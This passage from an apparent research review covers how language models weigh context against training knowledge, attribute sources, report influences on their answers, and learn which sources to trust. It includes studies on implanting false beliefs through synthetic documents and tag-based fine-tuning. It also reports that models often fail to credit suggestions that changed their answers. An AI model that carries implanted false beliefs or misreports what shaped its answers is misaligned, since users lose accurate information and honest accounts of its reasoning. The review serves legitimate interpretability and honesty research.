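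Heads may also be less specialised in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a related finding about specialised heads in its original setting, but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that changing the strength of some heads shifts a model's answers, though the effect varies with the subject of the question, especially in larger models. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Searches based on different kinds of relation between words find different sets of heads, but those sets share a component that promotes following the context in general. So models probably have partly separate routes for remembering and copying, but the labels "memory head" and "context head" describe only what a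 head does on one kind of prompt.

Shih and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations instead of a set of heads. They used prompts with true claims to calculate the average difference in activations between high- and low-authority claims. For false claims, they then swapped the activations' components along this direction between matched high- and low-authority prompts. By their measure, the swap closed 68% of the gap between how often Qwen2.5-7B followed high-authority prompts and how often it followed low-authority ones. It closed 56% of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B.

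Those percentages add together the effects of the swap on high- and low-authority prompts, so a swap that completely exchanged the two behaviours would score 200%. In Qwen, each swap moved the model about a third of the way to the other behaviour on average. The direction was fairly specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the difference, compared with 57% for one learned from materials.

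### A probe for where an answer came from

If a model draws on the prompt and its training in different ways, its activations may show which one an answer came from. But in experiments where the two conflict, a probe could learn to detect the conflict instead of the source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) avoided this by giving the model only one usable source at a time.

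The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, picked a name in each, and used three prompts to test whether the model could supply the name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. This produced a dataset of 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B).

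On a scale where 1 is perfect, a linear probe on a weighted blend of the layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, because passages about well-known facts tend to be worded differently. Wording therefore explains some, but not most, of the probe's success.

The probe also worked on other datasets without retraining. It was 92 to almost 100% accurate on reading questions whose answers the model didn't already know, and 96 to almost 100% accurate on trivia with no passage. A probe that only detected whether there was a passage would do just as well on these two tests. But when Brink and colleagues paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from training.

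The probe scored lower (0.72) when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, so it seems to rely partly on whether the answer appears in the text. On prompts that contradicted the model's knowledge, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, well below its scores without conflict. That was still better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts, which scored 0.64 to 0.76.

Using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer. When a question required parametric knowledge but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more common than when it used the right source. When the model needed the passage but relied on parametric knowledge, errors were about 30% more common. The error rate with the right source was therefore at least 59% of the rate with the wrong source in the first case (1 / 1.7) and about 77% in the second (1 / 1.3), so a warning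 that the model had used the wrong source would miss many errors. The comparison is only a correlation, since a difficult question might make a model both choose the wrong source and answer incorrectly.

### What a model consults when asked for its source

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) tests what a model draws on when a user asks where its answer came from. The model might reread the document, compare the answer with what it learned in training, or use a trace left from when it produced the answer.

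They could separate these because a model caches keys and values for every token it has processed, and the same question gets different keys and values when it follows different documents. Attention uses the keys to find a token and copies the values from it.

The researchers gave four models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a question. After each model answered, they edited its cache, then asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

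In one test, the model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one. The model never changed its report that the answer came from the document, although it could quote the replacement word for word.

In another experiment, the model answered "Paris" in two runs. It reported the document as its source in the run where the document gave Paris as the capital, and its own knowledge in the run where the document was about something else. When the researchers copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other, the reported source switched in 100% of cases in all four models. With longer passages from Wikipedia, it switched in 97 to 100% of cases.

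So the report depends on a trace of the earlier computation, and researchers can manipulate a simple component of that trace. In the two smaller models, pushing the cached values along a fitted direction reversed 98.9 to 100% of reports, while pushing them in random directions reversed at most 1.1%. A similar push while the model was still answering switched 51 to 85% of the answers themselves from one source to the other, even though the instructions favoured the original source.

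These results don't show how often the reports are right, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Their dialogues were also short, and the source question came straight after the answer. Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair tests suggest that models do much worse after a delay.

It is also unclear whether the trace shows that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. For example, when the document says that Paris is the capital, the expected report is "document", although the model would have answered "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

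### Reporting what changed the answer

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a truthful report, under which a model should credit a source only if it would have answered differently without that source. If a user suggests "Paris" and the model would have said "Paris" anyway, it should not credit the user. The distinction matters because the model's agreement is independent support for the user's suggestion only if the model would have given the same answer without it.

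To measure this, they ask the model a question with a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure," and then ask four more times without it. They count the suggestion as influential if the model first answers X and then gives X at most once in the four repeats. They count it as not influential if the model doesn't answer X at first, or if it gives X in at least three of the repeats. They leave out cases where the model first answers X and then gives X in exactly two repeats.

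The researchers prompt the model to end with a line that names any supplied information its answer depends on, or says "none". They score these lines by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. A model that always credits the user, or never does, scores 0.50.

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
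|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

The eleven frontier models tested scored between 0.50 and 0.66. They were much better at resisting wrong suggestions than at reporting when they had followed one. Wrong suggestions changed their answers on only 0.6 to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions.

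Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models to report better, using a method called CREDIT that needs no human labels. A model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The researchers run the removal test, rewrite only the final line of the response to match the result, and fine-tune the model on its own corrected responses.

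Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on the main test set from 0.49 to 0.86. This overstates the method's benefit, because a simple rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because most models rarely give the wrong answer a user suggests unless the suggestion influenced them. A better test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77 on this test, so the model had learned something that users couldn't work out by checking whether the answer matched.

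The improvement depended on which part of the response the researchers corrected. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the user's influence in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. Training with the correct final lines shuffled between examples also left the final answer's balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough to improve it.

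Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting other sources. Its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on all four types of source raised that score to 0.84 and also improved scores on two types the model had not been trained on. The score for claims backed by the user's expertise rose from 0.68 to 0.79, and the score for answers in tags attached to the question rose from 0.51 to 0.75. The score for notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, barely improved (0.62 to 0.63). When the prompt contained two conflicting sources, Qwen3-8B reached only 0.75. The trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer in just 8 to 9% of the cases where that answer had influenced them.

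The researchers examined 50 false credits and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false credits, the model named information it hadn't needed. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer taken from the prompt as its own knowledge.

A model could learn to give better reports by estimating from the question whether it would have known the answer, without observing its own computation. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it introspects. Afendulev and colleagues' method could help to settle this. Researchers could copy the cached question and answer between two runs of a model trained with CREDIT, leaving the visible text unchanged. If that also switched the model's final line, the line would depend on a trace of how the model had reached its answer and not only on how hard the question looked.

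## What does a model believe after training on texts that contradict each other?

What a model keeps of the disagreements among its training texts depends partly on what training rewards.

### Why prediction rewards matching frequencies

Suppose that 70% of the training texts about a bridge date it to 1900 and 30% to 1920, and that nothing else in a text indicates which date is coming. If the model gives 1900 a probability of q and 1920 the rest, its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

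loss = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives 1900 a probability of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 0.9. It is lowest at exactly 0.7, the share of texts that say 1900, whichever date is right. A model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training texts is matching frequencies.

"Around 1910" would be a poor prediction because no text contains that date. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for spreading probability across the dates the texts do contain, rather than choosing one in between.

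*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that if several authors are equally likely to have written a text, the best possible predictor assigns each answer the average of the probabilities those authors would assign it. As with sources A and B, that average alone doesn't show whether the model has merged the authors' views.

Real models come close to a looser version of frequency matching. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a model gave its confident answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training should correct the error. After pre-training, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction.

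### How one answer can win

A user usually sees one answer, not a set of probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable answer instead of sampling answers in proportion to their probability, the 70% date will appear every time. Zhang and colleagues show that this works like a majority vote among the people who produced the training data. They trained models on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and the models played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move.

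Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts by simulated experts describing a fictional world. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model was over 80% accurate when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed near 20% when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability. The experts made independent errors, so about 20 of them agreed on each right answer while the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones.

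A model that adopts the most frequent claim would also adopt a widely shared misconception. Abreu and colleagues argue that models can still learn the truth if authors write mostly about what they know, because correct claims then make up more of the text. In their experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate with enough of these authors, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

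In those cases the model favours the right answer because it is the most common one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training favours a correct answer that appears no more often than the wrong ones.

He trained models from scratch, so they started with no knowledge of mathematics. The main dataset had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the dataset the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

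Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose half the training answers to a problem are correct and the rest are split among 12 possible errors, the average in this dataset. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If it can't predict which error will appear, it gives each one 0.5 / 12, or about 0.042. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the errors together are just as probable.

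Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with every error that his generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)).

A frequency-matching model scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.0417) = 0.5, regardless of how many errors are possible. The table compares the two measures. For the consistent rule, the table includes only problems whose correct and false answers have the same length, because models assign higher probability to shorter answers.

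| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Random errors: share | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was nine points above an even split. Measured by pairwise comparison, the advantage was 37 points. At the same model size, the share was almost the same (59.4%) with a second dataset, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution.

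Small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they gave errors more probability than correct answers. On a related dataset with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

The preference persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct answer 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%.

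The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. The same was true of ordinary prose when Krestnikov consistently swapped names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs. Making the false rule more frequent could also lead models to prefer it. When 60% of the mathematical solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise comparison is fair because each problem has only one false answer.

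### What makes an error easy to reject

Krestnikov first thought that models favour whichever set of answers takes less information to store. A correct rule covers every problem, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. He has since withdrawn two experiments that seemed to support this explanation.

In the first, the corpus used several false rules for each type of problem, picking one at random each time. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but only because the second rule split the errors' probability between two answers. The correct answer's share of the probability stayed at 48%, so the higher win rate doesn't show that the models had trouble keeping track of which rule applied.

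The second experiment used a single false rule for multiplication, which added a number from a table to the true product. A longer table takes more information to store, so it should have made the rule easier to reject. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared only with the one error in the corpus. When compared with all the errors the rule could produce, its share fell slightly, to 51.3%. The models hadn't fully learned the longer tables, so they spread the errors' probability over many entries.

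The one-entry table is also an exception to the main finding. It is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer had an advantage over it at every size. Krestnikov notes that the table makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but he has not tested any explanation.

A later experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. It used larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) and scored every row of the table below against the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem.

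| How the corpus chose the error | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From two digits in the problem | 48.6–49.2% |
| From three digits in the problem | 47.6–48.8% |
| From one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

When a single digit determined the error, the models could partly learn the pattern, and the correct answer lost its advantage. But in the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still received 65% of the combined probability assigned to it and the particular error in the corpus. A share below 50% might therefore mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic, not that they favoured the false answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

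So training can remove errors that have no pattern, but it offers little protection against falsehoods that a model can learn to predict, such as well-organised misinformation. However, the evidence comes from small models and artificial problems, and the size of the effect may depend on the model's design. An older design with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time against random errors.

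Mathematics is also a favourable case, because correct answers follow from rules. Some facts have no pattern to learn, and Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. A true birthday is no easier to predict than a false one, so this mechanism wouldn't favour the true one.

### A preference for formal text

The style of the texts can settle a disagreement when neither frequency nor a pattern does. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of details, such as different birth dates and employers. Each set appeared in five biographies written in one style, such as that of newspaper articles or novels. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the biographies, then measured how often it gave the details from one style a higher probability than those from the other. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

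| Comparison | Details from the first style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspapers against novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports against novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese. In a fourth comparison, within one model family, the preference was stronger in larger models.

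Li and colleagues suggest that models learn in pre-training which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added plain biographies of other people that supported the details given in one style or the other. When both styles had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when the novels had nine times as much, the models preferred the novels. This supports their explanation, although they changed only the fine-tuning data and didn't test how the preference arises in pre-training.

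Style is an imperfect guide to truth, and later work suggests that models don't steadily stop relying on such surface cues as they train. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took models from different points in pre-training, showed them obvious cases, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. As training went on, models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true.

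### Two universities for one person

All these experiments measure what a model outputs. *Where Knowledge Collides* looked for the conflicting facts inside the model. The researchers wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography that named a different university or employer. They trained two copies of each of four models (1 to 4 billion parameters), one on all the biographies and the other on a clean set without the second biographies. Then they gave the models a biography that stopped just before the name of the disputed university or employer.

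The models trained on both versions kept both answers. GPT-2 XL gave them average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models were just as evenly split. The researchers also tried five phrasings for each person. For 49% of the people, GPT-2 XL ranked each answer first with at least one phrasing. The other models did so for 65 to 69%.

The researchers applied the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer to find where the answers compete. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. In GPT-2 XL, confidence rose together in the conflicted and clean copies until layer 40 of 48. The clean copy's confidence then rose to near certainty, while the conflicted copy's fell as probability moved to the rival answer. The other models followed a similar pattern.

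The researchers conclude that the model's answer forms early and that the conflict appears only in the last few layers. But this method of reading a model's layers is less reliable in the earlier ones, so both answers could already be there in a form that the final step can't decode.

They also tried to switch the model's answer to the rival one. In one test, they inserted the output of a single attention layer from the clean copy into the conflicted copy. In another, they picked the 30 attention heads that pushed most strongly towards the rival answer and multiplied their output by five. They repeated both tests on DynamicQA, a dataset about real people, places and events, adding false versions of some of its facts. The table shows how often the answer switched.

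| Model | One layer, fictional people | One layer, real subjects | Stronger heads, fictional people | Stronger heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 96% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62% | 43% | 92% | 57% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% | 30% | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 27% | 84% | 48% |

The most effective single layer was always among the last few. The researchers chose the stronger heads because these pushed towards the rival answer, which makes their success less surprising. Their success does show that the rival answer was still available when the model gave the other one.

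Both methods worked less well on real subjects. The pre-training data already covered these subjects, and the researchers couldn't control how often each answer appeared in it. The heads for the two answers also overlapped more. After the researchers removed heads that supported both answers, an average of 7 to 14 were left for each fictional conflict and 5 to 11 for each real one.

To test whether a model uses the same attention heads to settle conflicts on any subject, the researchers looked for heads that contributed strongly to the answer in at least half of the conflicts. They found between 5 and 27 per model. Replacing these heads' output with the clean copy's switched 5 to 52% of answers about fictional people and 3 to 29% of answers about real subjects, well below the best results with heads chosen for each conflict. The search was coarse, so it may have missed a shared mechanism,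 but the results fit a simpler explanation: separate parts of the model retrieve each answer, and the stronger signal determines which one the model gives.

### One record or several?

The evidence suggests that models keep several competing records rather than one merged record, at least when the models are small and have recently learned the conflicting facts. A model that had kept only one university would have no rival answer to strengthen, and a change of phrasing would be unlikely to produce one so often. But the test couldn't have revealed a compromise, because two university names have no average. Conflicting dates or quantities would be better for detecting one.

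A model can answer a direct question correctly even though a competing claim from its training still affects what it does. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. Some facts were still correct when the model was asked directly, but the false answer influenced which card it chose in a game that involved guessing capitals. In another test, the false documents were Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer gave the inflated number but still claimed that people had been arrested for arson.

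Storing two claims is also different from tracking who made them. The fictional biographies in *Where Knowledge Collides* had no named authors, so the models had no source to track. Changing the phrasing changed the models' answers, but no phrasing was associated with one version more than the other.

Disagreements that a model picks up naturally are even harder to interpret. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a review of how models use the two kinds of knowledge, describes measuring these disagreements by semantic entropy, which is how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. The review also calls for new measures. Semantic entropy alone can't distinguish a model that is unsure from one that switches between different authors' views.

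Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether claims stay linked to a kind of source. They repeated their comparison of newspapers and novels with test sentences written like a novel. The model still preferred the newspapers' version 64.8% of the time, almost the same as before, though it should have shifted toward the novels' version if it had linked each claim to its style. The preference for the newspapers' version did change a lot for some kinds of fact, falling from 80% to 57% for birth dates and rising from 64% to 84% for university subjects. The style of the test sentences clearly affected the answers, but not in the consistent way that a link between claim and source would produce.

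## Can training teach a model which sources to trust and where it read something?

Researchers can label the sources in a model's training text, then test whether the model gives more weight to a source that has been right before and whether it can later name the source of a claim. A model could have one ability without the other, just as someone may believe a report because it was in a newspaper they trust, then forget where they read it.

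Ordinary pre-training does little to teach a model which sources to trust or where it read something. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers usually discard a document's web address, author and date before training. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that a model trained this way has to tell sources apart mainly by style.

### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could learn which of two invented news sources to trust. They made up 60 chatbots and gave each a pair of conflicting descriptions, one labelled "TechNews" and the other "BusinessNews". For example, TechNews might say that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews says that it gives the opposite of any adjective.

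For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source label, which the researchers call demonstrations. Each demonstration agreed with one of the two sources, and the researchers varied how often that source was TechNews. The other 20 chatbots had no demonstrations, and after fine-tuning, the model had to state what each of those chatbots does.

| Demonstrations that agreed with TechNews | Test answers that agreed with TechNews |
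|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the last row neither source was more reliable, and the result was fairly close to an even split. In the other rows the model nearly always favored TechNews's description. Frequency matching can't explain this, because each test chatbot had one description from each source. The model must have carried over something it learned about TechNews from the other 40 chatbots.

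The model may have learned something quite shallow. The demonstrations had no label, so it could have learned only that unlabelled descriptions agree with TechNews. It also only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues required the model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

### Tags that change what a model learns

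GPT-3 learned about the sources and their claims at the same time, so it's unclear whether TechNews's track record changed how the model learned new claims or only which claims it recalled. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated these two possibilities by training in stages (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024).

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Separate training examples, called definitions, stated who each alias was. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz is Cleopatra. The first word is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. There were two main tags, one reliable and one unreliable.

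In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if one defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched the answers; for example, one might define abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK.

In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage included no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

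The model answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 training runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second stage, without any algorithm designed to do that.

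The tag could even outweigh direct evidence. In one variation, the reliable tag marked true definitions for 95% of its aliases, and the unreliable tag marked false definitions for 95% of its aliases. The model absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. A model could absorb the occasional errors of a usually reliable source in the same way.

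In one result that doesn't fit the rest, definitions with a third tag, new to the model, did better than those with the reliable tag on the direct question about names. The researchers couldn't explain this, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages. The main effect may come partly from the model learning to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

### Why a tag might have this effect

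Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that learning a definition also improves the answers to questions about its alias if training on either one changes the weights in similar directions. The first stage of training may leave the model with weights for which this happens more with definitions that carry the reliable tag than with those that carry the unreliable one.

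Their measurements support this. Before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, updates from definitions with the reliable tag aligned better with updates from the corresponding questions. The effect also weakened when the model processed more examples per update, as the theory predicts. But larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

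The second explanation is that the model stores definitions in slightly different places depending on their tag, and learns to retrieve only from the place that holds the reliable ones. It would store new definitions with the reliable tag there too, so it would also use them.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats both the chatbot and the tag experiments as inference to the best explanation. On this account, the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why other training data agrees with it. This description fits the behaviour but doesn't identify what changes in the weights.

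### Weaker effects in more realistic documents

Larger models showed more implicit meta-learning. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and the researchers also found it in Llama2-7B. But these experiments used toy data, and tests with more natural documents have been less encouraging.

Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the people and institutions in their synthetic training documents appeared, but this had no strong effect on how much the model believed the implanted facts. Adding disclaimers that the documents were false reduced belief only when the facts were egregiously false. These results may differ from Pythia's because Pythia's training included thousands of questions that tested each tag's reliability, whereas a model trained on documents about an institution must rely on what it already knows about that institution's reliability.

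More direct training can produce a stronger effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on documents that each follow a tag stating a fact, so that the models learn to treat whatever the tag states as true. After training on 100 facts, a model accepted about 54% of new facts placed in the tag without citing the prompt as its reason, and after 4,000 facts, it accepted about 76%. These beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they held up less well under challenge than beliefs from synthetic document fine-tuning. The training directly rewarded the model for accepting what the tag stated, so the model didn't have to infer from evidence whether the tag was reliable.

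### Training a model to cite what it read

None of this requires a model to name a source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to do so in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about several fictional people, and gave every document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

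TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, first trained on all the documents with their identifiers. It then trained to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the identifier of the document that contained each answer. The test used questions about the other half, which the model had read but never practised citing.

The position of the identifier mattered a lot. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the untested half correctly. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question and its answer contain only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first citation was right for 47.3% of those. A single identifier at the end could also work if the model recited the rest of the document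 before citing it.

Khalifa and colleagues also had to include several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. With only one order, the model can learn the identifier as the continuation of one passage. With shuffling, the same fact and identifier appear together after different text, which probably helps the model connect them directly.

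When two questions concerned people with the same surname, the model's ten most likely citations for each had little overlap, so it wasn't just guessing from surnames. Random eight-digit identifiers also worked as citations, though less well, with 39.8% of first citations correct.

### Citing real documents

Real documents are longer and express the same fact in many ways. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, each identified by its title. The models had to answer questions and cite sources without searching.

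Adding titles to the text barely worked. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked for Khalifa and colleagues, gave 2.5%.

Huang and colleagues then generated two kinds of training questions. Some named a document and asked about its contents, while others asked for an answer and the titles that supported it. Training on both kinds raised the share of correct citations to 32.6%, but required adding about seven times as much text as the original documents contained.

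They also tested how well the 7-billion-parameter model could name one of the fictional documents when given different clues.

| Training | Given the full document | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Titles added to the text | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| The same text, repeated more often | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Questions in both directions | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Repetition taught the model which title belongs to which document, but it couldn't use that knowledge to cite sources for its own answers until it practiced citing. Some of the improvement came from titles that were easy to guess, but about 40% of the model's citations were still correct when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right title did.

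GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations matched the right paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4.1 had no special training on these titles and the researchers couldn't restrict it to the list of valid ones. The result still shows that a model can know a lot about a subject without being able to cite its sources. GPT-4.1's citations were more accurate on Wikipedia questions (23.0%), where the title is often the name of the thing in question.

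A correct citation also doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. In Khalifa and colleagues' dataset, each fact originally came from only one document, so a correctly cited document was the source. But a fact on Wikipedia may appear on hundreds of other pages, and the model may have learned it from any of them.

### Web addresses in the training text

A simpler approach is to put each document's web address at its start during pre-training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters this way in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. A Wikipedia article, for example, would begin with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model could use the address to predict the text, but training didn't reward it for predicting the address.

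The resulting models' answers depended on the source named in the prompt, at least in a broad sense. A 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% on a set of commonsense questions with no web address in the prompt. Its score rose to 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and fell to 53.6% with that of the forum 4chan. Adding Wikipedia's address also made its text less toxic.

These tests show that a web address affects the quality and tone of what the model writes, but not that the model retrieves what a particular site claimed. The trivia site's address may have helped mainly by indicating that a quiz answer should follow. A better test would use two sites that disagree about the same fact and check whether the model's answer changes with the address.

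The general benefit to training didn't seem to depend on what the addresses meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model's average score over ten tasks stayed at 56.7%. The strings still grouped documents from the same site, and that appears to have been enough. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learned to give some groups more weight or only organised the text better.

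### What happens without the address

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model should infer an unstated source from the text so far and mix the predictions accordingly, as in the example with sources A and B. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can therefore make it write more like Reddit. If a label states that the source is Wikipedia, a model that relies on the label should keep writing like Wikipedia, whatever the style of the text so far.

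A model can come to depend too much on the label. The table shows the average scores of Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter models across ten tasks when the prompt had no address.

| Addresses during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| On every document | 50.3% |
| On 90% of documents, mixed with the rest | 56.4% |
| On every document until the last 10% of training | 56.7% |

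A small amount of text without addresses was therefore enough to prevent the damage. Whether addresses improve performance is less certain. Fan and colleagues trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter models and couldn't reproduce the benefit of removing addresses for the last 10% of training. They did find that mixing in documents without addresses throughout training helped. When the prompt had no address but included five worked examples, these models averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. With no examples, the difference was only 0.2 points.

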